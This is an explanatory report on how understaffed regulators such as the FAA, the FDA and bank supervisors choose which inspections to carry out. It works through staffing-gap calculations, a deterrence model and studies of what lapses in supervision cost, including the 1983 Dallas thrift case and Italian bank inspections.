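# How Understaffed Regulators Choose What to Inspect, and Which Routine Checks Go Undone

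## What inspection offices are required to do

An inspection office is the part of a regulatory agency that checks whether firms follow the rules. Its staff visit airline hangars, food plants or bank headquarters, examine records and equipment, write down any breaches they find and press the firm to correct them. Much of this work follows a fixed schedule, but the rest comes up without warning, after a crash, an outbreak of food poisoning or a tip from an employee. Often the same people have to do both.

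In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees airlines. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees nearly 80 percent of the food supply, while the Department of Agriculture oversees meat, poultry and some egg products. Several agencies supervise banks, including the Federal Reserve, the central bank. Inspection offices are often short of staff. In February 2026, a government watchdog found that the FAA had too few inspectors to oversee maintenance at United Airlines, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Resources ‘Insufficient’ to Oversee United Safety Risks* (2026). To judge what an office leaves undone, we need to know what it is required to do.

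### The kinds of oversight work

Agencies use different names, but the work comes down to six kinds.

*Licensing*, or *certification*, is required before a firm may operate or do something new. The FAA must verify that an applicant can fly safely and comply with the regulations before it issues a certificate. The FAA's *Air Carrier Oversight* explains that the agency assesses an airline again if the airline later wants to change the scope of its operation.

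A *routine inspection* is a check that inspectors make because it is due, without any sign of a problem. The *required interval* is the longest time that law or policy allows between two routine inspections of the same firm. A *for-cause inspection* follows an accident, a complaint, an outbreak or some other warning. The FDA's *Investigations Operations Manual* (2026), the handbook for the agency's investigators, also separates routine from for-cause inspections, but uses the term "surveillance" for the routine ones. It also includes pre-approval inspections, which investigators make while the agency reviews an application to market a new product.

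A *follow-up check* is a return to see whether the firm has corrected a fault found earlier. Two of the five responsibilities that the FAA (2021) listed in a report to Congress are to fix problems quickly and to bring the firm back into full compliance in a way that prevents a recurrence. The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG) found that the FAA office responsible for SkyWest Airlines had left one maintenance issue unresolved for more than four years. The office's inspectors also did not always notice when a violation was a repeat of an old one, and an inspector who misses that may accept the same small fix repeatedly.

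*Analysis of firms' data* requires no visit. FAA analysts review a near-real-time log of accidents and incidents, along with reports of equipment trouble, pilots' deviations from instructions and violations that airlines disclose voluntarily. *Writing up results* takes more labor than outsiders tend to assume. FAA inspectors check the quality of their own entries, which software and a human reviewer then check again before anyone uses them to judge the airline.

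| Kind of work | FAA office assigned to one airline | FDA at food plants | Examiners at a large bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing or certification | Assessing a new airline, or an existing one that wants to change its operation | Registration only; a food plant needs no FDA license to open | Reviewing applications for charters and mergers |
| Routine inspection | Recurring assessments of, for example, maintenance | Unannounced visits at least every three or five years | Scheduled examinations of lending, capital and risk management |
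| For-cause inspection | Investigating an accident or incident | Visiting after an outbreak, a complaint or a whistleblower's report | An extra examination after a sudden loss |
| Follow-up check | Confirming that a maintenance fault has gone and stayed gone | Returning after a warning letter or a seizure | Testing whether the bank has repaired a weak control |
| Analysis of firms' data | Equipment reports, voluntary disclosures | Complaints, recalls, earlier inspection reports | Balance sheets and other regulatory filings |
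| Writing up results | Entries in the national oversight database | A list of observations, then a full report | A report to the bank and a rating |

### How the three systems are organized

An FAA office assigned to a large airline oversees it through the Safety Assurance System, a set of procedures and the software used to carry them out. A principal inspector draws up a risk-based plan of assessments, and a frontline manager assigns people to them, starting with the highest risks. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan* for fiscal 2026 lists six inspector specialties, including maintenance, avionics, dispatch and cabin safety.

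These inspectors examine an airline in two ways. In a design assessment, they judge whether its procedures would meet the standards if everyone followed them. In a performance assessment, they check whether the procedures work in practice. The principal inspector reads what they collected and decides whether to affirm the airline's performance. If the principal inspector does not affirm it, he or she must act, and the office tracks what is done. A separate national team evaluates airlines in more depth, selecting them about 12 months after initial certification.

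Food inspection, by contrast, covers a great many plants and has no resident inspectors. *FDA Food Safety Inspections*, a January 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, counted about 75,000 domestic facilities subject to FDA inspection at the end of fiscal 2023. The FDA classed more than 17,000 of them as high-risk because of the hazards of the food, the plant's record or the quality of its own safety controls. Investigators from 19 district offices cover the domestic facilities, and states do about a third of the routine inspections under contract. About 125,000 foreign plants are also subject to inspection. The FDA generally notifies those plants in advance so that investigators don't travel overseas to find a plant closed.

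A visit to a domestic plant takes one to four days. According to FDA officials, the average cost in August 2024 was about $28,600 for a high-risk plant and $14,900 for any other.

Bank examiners resemble the FAA office more than the FDA district. At the largest banks, a dedicated team follows one bank all year, and what it looks for is harder to identify than a dirty conveyor belt. In *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, the economists Thomas Eisenbach, David Lucca and Robert Townsend distinguish regulation from supervision by the information each can use. Regulation relies on "hard" facts, such as how much capital a bank holds. Supervisors can also use "soft" ones, such as whether the bank's executives sideline its risk managers when making important decisions.

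Federal Reserve supervisors rate bank holding companies from 1 (safest) to 5. Three economists estimated that a bank rated 3 receives 66 percent more supervisory hours than a similar bank rated 1, and that doubling a bank's size adds 62 percent.

### Law, policy and judgment

Some of these duties come from Congress, some from the agency's headquarters and some from the inspector on site. When staff hours run short, the source of a duty determines who may drop it. Only Congress can lengthen an interval that it wrote into law, while headquarters can rewrite its own policies. An inspector can cut a walk-through from three hours to one, quite possibly without anyone else knowing.

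Of the three systems, the FDA has the clearest legal duty. Under the Food Safety Modernization Act of 2011, it must inspect each high-risk domestic plant at least once every three years and all other domestic plants at least once every five. A 2022 law added annual inspections of infant formula plants. The Federal Deposit Insurance Act also requires a full on-site examination of banks every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition.

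Aviation law relies more on broad powers. Congress has authorized the Secretary of Transportation to inspect air operators, and older FAA guidance describes surveillance as a significant duty, but the FAA sets most of the schedule itself. Its *National Flight Standards Work Program Guidelines* (2026), issued on August 13, restate the policy staff follow when planning a year's surveillance. The edition for fiscal 2026 applied to foreign airlines and crop-dusting operators, among others. The equivalent for the big US airlines is the principal inspector's plan.

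Agency policy can also be in tension with the law. Beginning in fiscal 2024, the FDA made a one-time adjustment to its schedule for lower-risk plants so that investigators could reach overdue high-risk plants sooner. The five-year legal interval did not change, and GAO reported that FDA officials said they would continue to measure the agency's performance against it.

Inspectors use their own judgment for whatever the rules don't settle, which is a lot. Under the FDA's manual, the depth of an inspection depends partly on the plant's history and on "conditions found as the inspection progresses". An investigator who came about one problem and notices another should pursue that too, "as time permits". Bank examiners' work is almost entirely judgment, and they can mistake a sound bank for a troubled one or the reverse.

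### A food inspection from start to finish

Before visiting a food plant, the investigator reads its file: earlier inspection reports, recalls, enforcement actions and consumer complaints, including any that a colleague has marked for attention at the next visit. The assignment and the FDA's program for that type of food set the scope of the inspection. Because the visit is unannounced, the investigator also checks the plant's registration, website and posted hours for signs that it is still in business.

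On arrival, an FDA investigator finds the most senior person on site, shows credentials and hands over Form 482, the notice of inspection. The investigator then explains the visit and walks through the premises as early as possible. The walk-through is part of the inspection, but it also helps the investigator decide what to examine more closely, based on housekeeping, the flow of production, possible sources of contamination and employees' habits. This order can change. For example, if a complaint alleges that workers fill in production records after the fact, the FDA manual suggests going to the production line immediately, before the introductory meeting.

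If managers refuse entry, the investigator leaves the notice with them, goes away and calls a supervisor, who may seek a warrant. Otherwise the investigator watches the processes, reads the records and examines products, taking an official sample if something looks wrong. The investigator tells managers about problems during the visit, and immediately reports to the supervisor any evidence that a product will probably cause serious illness or death.

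Before leaving, the investigator gives the firm written observations on Form 483. The FDA encourages a written reply within 15 business days, at least for the clinical research inspections covered in IPN's *FDA guidance (Dec 2025)*. The investigator also writes a full establishment inspection report, and the agency classifies the outcome. The main classes, from least to most severe, are "no action indicated", "voluntary action indicated" and "official action indicated". In fiscal 2022, a seafood plant with a leaking roof, dust in a refrigeration unit and crumbling concrete received "voluntary action indicated". A plant without a required food safety plan can receive "official action indicated".

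Finally, each inspection resets the deadline for the next one. If investigators visited a high-risk plant on October 1, 2022, the FDA's tracking software would show the next inspection as due by October 1, 2025.

### Why a visit that finds nothing still matters

Many routine inspections turn up little or nothing, which makes them look like the obvious thing to cut. The standard reply comes from the economist Gary Becker, who argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people decide whether to break a rule much as they make other choices, by comparing what they stand to gain with what they can expect to lose. Applied to a firm, the expected loss is the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty. The firm breaks the rule when

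gain > chance of detection × penalty

A hypothetical food plant could save $40,000 a year by skimping on cleaning, but getting caught would cost it $200,000 in penalties and lost production. Inspectors come on average once every three years, and a visit exposes the skimping three times out of four. The chance of getting caught in any one year is therefore about 1/3 × 3/4, or 25 percent. That makes the expected loss $50,000 a year, which is $10,000 more than the plant would save by skimping.

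If the average gap between visits grows to five years, the chance of detection drops to 15 percent and the expected loss to $30,000, so the plant saves money by skimping. This becomes true once the gap exceeds three years and nine months. Rushed inspections can have the same effect even when visits stay on schedule. If inspectors catch the problem only half the time, the expected loss at a three-year gap is about $33,000, and the plant again saves money by skimping.

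In theory, a larger penalty could make up for less frequent inspections. With five years between inspections, any penalty above about $267,000 would be enough. In practice, penalties are limited because a firm cannot pay more than it owns, and regulators often prefer repair to punishment. The FDA encourages plants to correct faults voluntarily, and the FAA concentrates strong enforcement on intentional violations. This approach may well be sensible, but it lowers the penalty a firm can expect for a first offense, so deterrence depends more on the chance of detection.

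The calculation also assumes that the plant cannot guess when inspectors will come. If an office always waited the full three years, a manager could skimp on compliance for two and a half of them with little risk of being caught. Many violations also involve no calculation. A plant manager who has misunderstood a rule needs someone to point out the mistake, which a larger penalty won't do.

The central point still holds despite these complications, and it applies to banks too. In the model behind the Liberty Street Economics post, monitoring gives supervisors better information to act on and also discourages banks from taking excessive risks. An office's files contain almost no evidence of the second benefit, because an inspector who finds a clean plant cannot tell whether it would have been clean without the prospect of a visit.

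## Comparing required work with available staff hours

Before managers can choose which inspections to skip, they need to know how many they will have to skip. They can list every duty, multiply how often it falls due by the staff hours it takes, and add up the results. They then compare the total with the office's *usable hours*, the staff hours left for oversight after leave, training, travel and administration. Accurate figures for the hours are hard to get.

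### A worked example

A hypothetical food inspection office has ten investigators, each with 2,080 paid hours a year. Leave and public holidays take 300 of those hours, training 100, travel 200 and administration 230. That leaves 1,250 usable hours per person, or 12,500 for the office. Its duties look like this:

| Duty | Times a year | Hours each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine inspection of 150 high-risk plants, every three years | 50 | 80 | 4,000 |
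| Routine inspection of 500 other plants, every five years | 100 | 50 | 5,000 |
| For-cause inspections | 30 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Follow-up checks | 40 | 30 | 1,200 |
| Weekly review of complaints and recalls | 52 | 25 | 1,300 |
| Total | | | 14,500 |

The office is 2,000 staff hours short. If managers cut no other work, the office will miss 40 of the 100 lower-risk inspections due each year. Closing the gap would take two more trained investigators.

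If one of the ten staff resigns, usable hours fall by a tenth, to 11,250, but the duties stay the same. The office then misses 65 lower-risk inspections instead of 40, and coverage of lower-risk plants drops from 60 percent to 35 percent. The whole loss falls on these inspections because managers protect the rest of the work.

Counting only the time on site makes the gap look smaller than it is. The FDA's costs suggest how much that leaves out. Even if one investigator spent the full four days at a high-risk plant, the average cost of $28,600 would come to almost $900 for each hour on site, so most of the money must pay for other things, such as preparation, travel, laboratory work, reports and overheads.

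For-cause inspections are also easy to leave out of the required work because nobody knows when they will come. An average from the past few years is only a rough guide, but using it is much better than counting none. Travel time should be counted only once, either as a deduction from paid hours or as part of the hours for each inspection.

### The FDA's domestic inspections

The GAO report of January 2025 has enough data for a rough national version of this calculation. About 17,000 high-risk plants are each due for inspection every three years, which requires some 5,700 inspections a year. Another 58,000 plants are each due every five years, which requires 11,600 more, for a total of roughly 17,300. Inspections cost an average of $28,600 at high-risk plants and $14,900 at the others, so the annual bill would be about $335 million.

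This assumes that nothing is overdue when the year begins. GAO found that 22,414 domestic plants were due for inspection in fiscal 2023, including plants that investigators had missed earlier. The FDA inspected 7,590 of them, attempted to inspect another 3,481 and did not get to the remaining 11,343.

The FDA's own totals average 8,353 domestic inspections a year for fiscal 2018 to 2023, which would be 48 percent of the required 17,300. However, GAO does not specify whether the 8,353 includes the roughly one-third of routine inspections that states do under contract. If it does not, adding the states' work would bring the total to about 12,500, or 73 percent.

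The FDA fell short on both readings, but the shortfall is almost twice as large on one as on the other. Both percentages are somewhat too high because the FDA's totals include inspections that investigators attempted but could not complete. The $335 million figure is also inexact because it applies the FDA's cost to every inspection, and a state's inspection may cost more or less. Anyone making this comparison for another agency should check that the work due and the work done are counted for the same inspectors.

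### Three figures for foreign plants

For foreign food plants, there are three very different answers to the question of how many inspections the FDA should plan.

In the 2011 food safety law, Congress told the FDA to inspect at least 600 foreign food plants within a year and then to at least double the number in each of the next five years. Doubling 600 five times gives 19,200 inspections a year, which the FDA has treated as its legal target ever since. The most it has done in a year is 1,727, in fiscal 2019.

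In January 2015, GAO recommended that the FDA work out how many foreign inspections would be enough to keep imported food safe. The FDA finished an analysis in May 2023 and concluded that 4,695 a year would be enough when combined with its other safety programs. But officials told GAO that they did not have the staff to do that many, had not given the analysis to Congress and did not use the number in planning. Instead, they estimated how many inspections their existing staff could do, which was 1,008 for fiscal 2024.

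| Basis of the figure | Inspections a year | Average gap between visits, for 125,000 plants | Cost at $38,700 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2011 law, as the FDA reads it | 19,200 | 6.5 years | $743 million |
| The FDA's analysis of the optimal number | 4,695 | 27 years | $182 million |
| The FDA's projection from capacity | 1,008 | 124 years | $39 million |

The gaps are only averages, since the FDA concentrates on plants it considers riskier.

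Managers need a target based on capacity, because they can't send people they don't have. But if that is the only target, it can't reveal a shortage or give Congress a reason to pay for more investigators, because it shrinks with the staff. If the FDA plans 1,008 inspections and completes them all, it has met its plan while doing 21 percent of the optimal number in its own analysis. If half of the investigators then left, the next plan might fall to about 500, and the agency could again report that it had done everything it planned.

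The target of 19,200 was impossible to meet, and GAO concluded that it was of no use for measuring the FDA's performance. The most useful of the three figures is probably 4,695, which the agency set aside. In the summer of 2026, FDA officials were again studying how many foreign inspections to conduct each year, according to NDTV's *Cyclospora Outbreak Follows Years Of Declining Foreign Food Inspections*.

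The FDA also had no estimate of the staff it would need abroad. In July 2024, it had 20 investigators dedicated to foreign inspections, and officials could not tell GAO whether that was the right number. Those 20 did about 35 percent of the foreign inspections, or about 18 each if the yearly total is 1,008. At that pace, 4,695 inspections would take about 266 full-time investigators, and the FDA had only 432 for all its food inspections. Investigators who normally inspect domestic plants did the other 65 percent, so most foreign inspections also take hours the agency needs for domestic ones.

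### How the FAA estimates the inspectors it needs

The FAA uses the same calculation in its staffing model, which it describes in its workforce plan for fiscal 2026. Inspectors record their hours by type of work, and each year the FAA calculates the average time for each activity. Analysts then forecast how often inspectors will perform each activity over the next ten years, based largely on expected industry growth. Multiplying the two gives the hours required. The FAA also projects time for training, administration, leave and travel, and specialists adjust the results for newer areas such as drones.

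For example, if one type of assessment took 30 hours on average and the FAA expected to do 1,000 of them, it would need 30,000 hours. At 1,250 usable hours per inspector, that would take 24 inspectors.

The weakness of this approach is that it treats past practice as the standard. The FAA says the model estimates the staff needed to maintain the current level of effort as the industry grows or shrinks. If overstretched inspectors have been finishing those assessments in 24 hours instead of 30, the average falls and the estimate drops from 24 inspectors to about 19. The shortage then makes the office appear to need fewer people. This is the same capacity problem the FDA has, but it is harder to spot.

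The FAA says it tries to measure how activities change when staffing rises or falls, which should help, but its 2026 plan contains no such figures. An office could check its own averages by asking experienced inspectors how long a proper assessment takes and comparing their answers with the recorded hours.

An earlier version of the model had more basic problems. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA Lacks a Reliable Model for Determining the Number of Flight Standards* (2013) found that the estimated national shortage ranged from 389 to 935 employees across six sets of results between April 2010 and January 2013. The office overseeing Delta Air Lines appeared to be 8 people short in April 2010, 40 over in January 2011, 63 short a year later and 52 over by January 2013.

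FAA officials blamed the surplus of 40 on a database that greatly undercounted Delta's line stations, the outlying airports where an airline services its planes. The model also still used task times from a 2008 survey and left out some of inspectors' work, including oversight of the private individuals the FAA authorizes to carry out checks on its behalf.

FAA officials could also miss a real shortage because they did not trust the model's results. The model showed that one office was 34 inspectors short. Managers there generally agreed that they needed more people, and inspectors said they could not do enough inspections to assess their airlines' risks fully. Yet the FAA had not investigated whether results like this one were accurate. It requested no additional positions in its fiscal 2013 budget, although the model showed a national shortage of 389.

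The FAA has fixed some of this, most obviously by replacing the old survey with recorded hours. The FAA (2022) reported that it had fully or partly carried out most of the 25 recommendations of the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body whose 2006 study had led to the new model. The council wanted a clear account of the work that inspectors don't do because of staff shortages. The 2026 plan includes forecasts of hiring, losses and headcount, but no such account. This is a serious omission, because knowing which inspections won't happen would help a legislator more than knowing how many staff the agency lacks.

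Auditors were still finding gaps in the FAA's planning in 2026. According to a Bureaucracy Times blog post, *The FAA Cannot Define Who Keeps You Alive Up There* (2026), an inspector general's report in September found that no workforce plan covered 10,808 employees in jobs the FAA itself classes as critical or related to public safety. They included the inspectors who check runway lighting and emergency equipment at airports. FAA officials replied that they prepare only the plans the law requires. GAO (2026) also found that the Transportation Department had not consistently assessed staffing and skills gaps in its most important jobs.

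### Why shortages last

An agency that knows the size of its staff shortage may still struggle to fix it. In fiscal 2025, the FAA hired 338 safety inspectors and lost 424. It plans to hire 351 in fiscal 2026 and expects to lose an average of 292 a year over the next decade. If losses fall to that average immediately, the agency will have a net gain of 59 inspectors in 2026. If they stay at the 2025 level, it will have a net loss of 73.

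The FAA's long-term plan is ambitious given that record. The agency projects growth from 4,086 inspectors to 4,888 by fiscal 2035, a net gain of about 80 a year, according to AVweb's *FAA Calls For More Safety Inspectors, Engineers*. The Transportation Department's deputy inspector general testified that the inspector shortage was making it hard for the FAA to complete all required safety inspections, according to Bloomberg Government's *FAA Inspector Shortage Threatens Air Safety, Watchdog Warns* (2026).

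Hiring can reduce the hours an office has for inspections before it increases them. FDA officials estimate that fully training an investigator takes about two years, and senior colleagues do some of the training, which leaves them less time for their own inspections.

The FAA's initial technical courses are shorter, at one to 15 weeks, but only because it recruits people who already know aviation. The average employee in its safety organization joined at 46 and is now 54. People with that experience can also work for airlines and manufacturers, so the FAA has to compete on pay. It offers some recruits $25,000 if they take a post in a hard-to-fill location and commit to three years.

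At the FDA, almost a quarter of the 432 investigators were already eligible to retire in July 2024. Officials told GAO that the agency had kept hiring, but not fast enough to outpace its losses. Inspectors who work abroad can spend half or more of their working time traveling, NDTV reported, and that schedule has long driven people to leave.

Even so, vacancies explain only a small part of the FDA's gap. Its 432 investigators filled 90 percent of the positions the agency was allowed, so filling the rest would have added about 48 people, or 11 percent. That is far too few to inspect the 11,343 domestic plants the agency missed in fiscal 2023, let alone thousands more abroad.

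Congress gave the FDA new duties without paying for enough staff to carry them out. Before the 2011 food safety law passed, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the FDA would need about $1.4 billion over five years to implement it. Lawmakers approved only a fraction of that, according to ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization.

States can't easily make up the difference either. Don Schaffner, a food scientist at Rutgers University, said in FoodNavigator-USA's *Trump purge at FDA and USDA triggers food safety ‘brain drain’* that many states already struggle to find people to fulfill their inspection contracts.

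### What happened when the FDA lost its support staff

An office can also lose usable hours without losing any inspectors. The FDA lost 3,859 employees in 2025 and 473 more in early 2026, leaving 16,602, according to personnel data FoodNavigator-USA collected. The Trump administration promised to spare food safety inspectors, but it cut many of the people who supported them.

ProPublica reported in November 2025 that 65 percent of the staff in the FDA divisions that coordinated travel and budgets had left or been fired. Investigators then had to book their own flights, obtain visas and diplomatic passports, and coordinate with foreign authorities. Unpaid expense claims rose above $1 million, a former employee said, and some investigators waited months for reimbursement, which made them reluctant to travel again. The FDA had typically done about 110 foreign food inspections a month. That number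 fell by almost half in March 2025, and the year's total through July was nearly 30 percent lower than in similar periods of the previous two years.

If an investigator makes 18 trips a year and each one requires two more days of bookings, visa forms and expense claims, the extra paperwork takes 36 working days a year, or more than seven weeks.

ProPublica's reporters used the FDA's public database, where results usually appear 45 to 90 days after an inspection. To check that they weren't just seeing late entries, they ran the same analysis on domestic inspections, which had continued almost uninterrupted. That makes a data problem unlikely and fits the explanation that losing travel staff was the cause, since domestic trips don't require visas.

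It doesn't quite settle the matter, because many senior investigators retired during the same months. FDA investigators usually start with domestic plants and move to foreign ones as they gain experience, so a wave of retirements might also have reduced foreign inspections the most. According to *Cyclospora outbreaks expose a U.S. food safety system that's been crumbling* (Rogelberg, 2026), the FDA later told Fortune that staffing changes and layoffs had not affected any investigators. Even if that is true of the layoffs, it does not address the point about support staff.

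News organizations give different totals for foreign food inspections but agree that the number has fallen. NDTV reported 1,140 in fiscal 2025, down 17 percent in a year. Rogelberg counted 723, down from 805, and 214 in the first half of fiscal 2026, which included a government shutdown. HealthDay's *Summer’s Produce Outbreaks Expose Gaps In FDA Oversight Of Imported Food* (2026) cites a Washington Post investigation that put the 2025 figure at 1,024.

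Inspection numbers had still not recovered by mid-2026. IBTimes UK's *FDA Completed Just 5% of Foreign Food Inspection Target* (2026) gives a one-year rolling average of about 84 inspections, apparently per month, in June 2026, down from 103 in June 2024 and 154 in June 2019.

One response is to spend fewer hours on each visit, though inspectors might then find fewer problems. In the hypothetical ten-person office, cutting each lower-risk inspection from 50 hours to 30 would close the 2,000-hour gap. The administration has proposed a pilot program of one-day inspections. But Michael Rogers, who spent nearly 35 years in inspection roles at the FDA, told reporters that these short visits are not equivalent to traditional ones, which can take a week or more when there are serious problems to document.

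The FDA has rehired some of the travel staff and, according to HealthDay, is asking Congress for $9 million for foreign inspections and the power to charge foreign plants fees that could raise another $71 million. At $38,700 per inspection, the $9 million would pay for about 230 inspections, and the full $80 million would pay for about 2,070. Adding 2,070 to the Post's count of current inspections gives a total of roughly 3,100 a year, which is triple the current number but still a third below the 4,695 that the FDA judged optimal. The agency would also have to find and train the investigators before it could do the extra inspections.

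## The evidence on what inspections prevent

If firms consider their chance of being caught, fewer inspections should lead to more violations. The increase is hard to measure because the most obvious comparison gives the wrong answer.

### Why simple comparisons mislead

Firms that inspectors visit usually look worse than firms they don't, because inspectors go where they expect trouble. Suppose an office inspects 100 dangerous factories, which then average nine injuries a year, and doesn't inspect 100 safer ones, which average four. Even if each visit prevented one injury a year, comparing the two groups would make inspections appear to more than double injuries.

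Comparing the same factory before and after a visit can mislead in the other direction. Levine (2012) told a congressional committee in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* that injury rates usually fall soon after a sharp rise. If a bad year prompts the visit, the inspector may get credit for a drop in injuries that would have happened anyway.

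It is also hard to measure what inspections prevent from firms' own injury logs, because inspectors often make firms keep fuller records. In the late 1980s, the federal workplace safety agency fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled.

These difficulties help explain why earlier research on workplace inspections gave mixed results. Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, describe several studies that found no effect. Another found that citations cut days lost to injury by 23 percent in larger plants, though some of that drop may have been recovery after a bad year.

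To get around this, researchers look for cases in which the number of inspections changed for reasons unrelated to how risky the firms were. Staff shortages sometimes create such cases. When an office can't visit every firm on its list, chance or logistics may decide which ones it skips, and researchers can see what happens at those firms without a visit.

### Two supervisors for five states

In 1983, the federal office that supervised savings and loan associations in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Savings and loans, also called thrifts, took deposits and lent mostly to home buyers. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) uses the move to study what thrifts do when supervision nearly stops.

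The office moved because Dallas had a better airport and Texas had been trying to get the office since the 1950s, not because of the condition of the thrifts. The move took only a few months and the relocation packages were meager, so 37 of the 48 employees in the supervision division resigned, including its chief.

Nine of the eleven who moved were clerical or administrative staff. The other two, Bill Churchill and Charles Brooks, were the only field agents left to cover nearly 500 thrifts spread over 550,000 square miles. They divided the territory along the Red River. Later in the savings and loan crisis, a supervisor normally handled no more than three thrifts.

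Thrifts also had examiners, who reported to Washington and checked the books for technical compliance but could not demand corrections. Supervisors judged the quality of a thrift's loans and managers and pressed its board to fix problems. Fewer examiners than supervisors left, but the number of examinations also dropped sharply and did not recover until 1986. In fiscal 1984, 43 percent of the Dallas district's examiners were trainees, about twice the national share.

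Kandrac and Schlusche looked only at federally chartered thrifts, which followed nearly identical rules across the country. They measured the share of each thrift's assets in property investments riskier than home mortgages, mainly loans for commercial buildings, land and construction. They subtracted the change in other districts from the change in the Dallas district, a method called difference-in-differences. It works only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without the relocation, as they had before it.

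At the end of 1982, these riskier investments made up 9.8 percent of assets at the average thrift in the Dallas district. After the move, the share rose 5 percentage points more than it did elsewhere, or 3.3 to 3.6 points more when Kandrac and Schlusche allowed for differences in local economies and in the thrifts' own finances. These figures are averages through June 1985. The gap kept growing and was more than 7 points by the end of that year.

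Thrifts had very little capital to absorb losses on these investments. By one conservative measure, their net worth in the mid-1980s averaged less than 1 percent of assets. If a thrift with a net worth of 1 percent of assets put another 5 percent of its assets into risky property, losing a fifth of that money would wipe out its net worth.

In early 1986, ten other districts agreed to lend a total of 250 supervisors and examiners for six weeks. Many thrifts had not had a full examination for two or three years. Enforcement actions rose 76 percent above the previous year's level, and the additional risk-taking stopped, as would be expected if the lack of supervision had caused it. But oil prices collapsed at about the same time, which could have discouraged property lending in Texas and Louisiana even if no examiners had come.

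### Oil, Texas and other explanations

Oil is the most obvious rival explanation, because the district included two of the country's main oil states and high oil prices had fed a property boom. Kandrac and Schlusche tested this and other explanations by repeating their calculation with several comparison groups.

| Comparison | What it tests | Extra rise in risky assets, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
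| Dallas district and all other districts | Main estimate | 3.3 to 5.0 |
| Dallas district and the neighboring Atlanta district | Differences between the South and other regions | 2.7 to 4.7 |
| Dallas district and similar thrifts elsewhere | Differences in size, age and finances | 3.3 to 5.1 |
| Arkansas and Missouri | Oil, which mattered little in either state | 4.7 to 9.1 |
| Dallas district and five other oil states | Oil, which mattered in both groups | 2.9 to 4.1 |
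| Texas and the rest of the Dallas district | Whether Texas produced the result | No significant difference |

The Arkansas comparison is the most persuasive evidence that oil does not explain the thrifts' risk-taking, because oil contributed less than 2 percent of that state's output on average. Arkansas thrifts still took on much more risk than thrifts across the border in Missouri, which belonged to another district. The comparison's weakness is that it involves only two states.

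Texas was notorious for reckless thrifts, but its state laws probably don't explain the rise. Federal rules determined what the thrifts in this study could invest in, and the other four states saw a similar rise. The comparison is imprecise, though. With all the controls included, the data are consistent with a rise in Texas anywhere from about 3 points smaller to 2 points larger than in the rest of the district.

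Kandrac and Schlusche found no tendency for the thrifts with the least capital to increase their risk the most. This is evidence against another explanation, that thrift owners were gambling because they were already close to insolvency.

Kandrac and Schlusche also checked commercial banks, which operated in the same property markets and could make the same loans but answered to different supervisors. Banks in the Dallas district that resembled the thrifts showed no significant rise in risky lending. They describe the bank estimates, 0.003 to 0.004, as about a thousandth of the effect on thrifts. The margins of error are also hundreds of times smaller than those for thrifts, so the bank figures may be fractions rather than percentages. In that case, the effect on banks would be 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, still only about a tenth of the effect on thrifts.

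A combination of causes is harder to rule out. Congress had passed laws in 1980 and 1982 that let thrifts make more of these investments, and thrifts in a booming region had more reason to use their new powers. Commercial banks had more experience with such lending and might have responded differently. The Arkansas result counts against this explanation but can't rule it out. The loss of supervisors remains the best explanation for most of the rise.

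The failures that followed were expensive. Between 1983 and 1990, failed thrifts in the Dallas district cost the government insurance fund 80.7 percent of their assets. The next highest figure was 35.7 percent, in the Topeka district. For failed commercial banks, the Dallas district ranked only seventh of twelve, at 15.5 percent.

Part of the cost came from delay. A year before they closed, failed thrifts in the Dallas district had about three times the odds of being below the minimum net worth as failed thrifts elsewhere. The district had too few supervisors to close them promptly, and they kept losing money in the meantime.

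The evidence on costs is weaker than the evidence on risk-taking because too few thrifts failed before 1983 for a before-and-after comparison. The evidence that more thrifts failed is also indirect. Kandrac and Schlusche used other districts to estimate how much each type of investment raised the odds of failure. By their figures, the average shift in investments in the Dallas district would raise a thrift's odds of failing in a given year by only about 8 percent. The published version, *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021), adds that the Dallas thrifts grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital.

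### The effect of one visit

The Dallas district lost almost all its supervisors for more than two years. Most understaffed offices have much smaller gaps, perhaps missing a visit to one firm this year and to another the next. *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues, 2020), a study of small mutual banks in Italy, comes closer to this more common situation.

Each year from 2010 to 2017, the Bank of Italy screened these banks and found about 143 eligible for an on-site inspection. It inspected about 77 of them and did not visit the other 66 or so. A confidential computer program ranked the banks, and the number of visits in each region depended on how many inspectors were available.

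The inspections were unexpected and thorough. A team of about five people spent an average of 66 days on each one, reading loan files and the bank's emails with borrowers. Within a quarter, inspected banks had increased their recorded bad loans by about 3.6 percent and their provisions for losses by 3.8 percent, compared with uninspected banks. The uninspected banks were probably hiding similar losses.

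Inspected banks' total lending also fell by about 2.3 percent and took seven quarters to recover. The banks cut credit only to failing firms that they had been keeping in business with new loans, and they lent more to healthier firms. Board members became more likely to leave, and the banks hired more staff for their internal control units.

The main doubt is whether the ranking selected banks that were already different. The researchers did not have the exact ranking formula or the ranks of the uninspected banks. But inspected and uninspected banks looked similar beforehand, and the results held up when the researchers compared inspected banks only with other inspected banks visited at different times.

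These figures leave out deterrence. The banks that went uninspected did not know they had been on the list, so they had the same reason to fear a visit as the banks that were inspected. The study therefore measures what inspectors find and correct. A shortage of inspectors could do more harm if banks knew about it.

Results for larger banks point the same way. *Effectiveness of supervisory activities in mitigating banks' commercial real estate risk* (Jo, Demartis and Palligkinis, June 2026) covers 22 euro area banks that had on-site inspections of their commercial property lending. Afterwards, the ratio of provisions to bad loans was 12 to 15 percentage points higher at these banks than at banks without such an inspection, and the increase lasted at least two years. Supervisors chose the banks by risk, however, so the authors do not treat this as proof that the inspections caused the increase.

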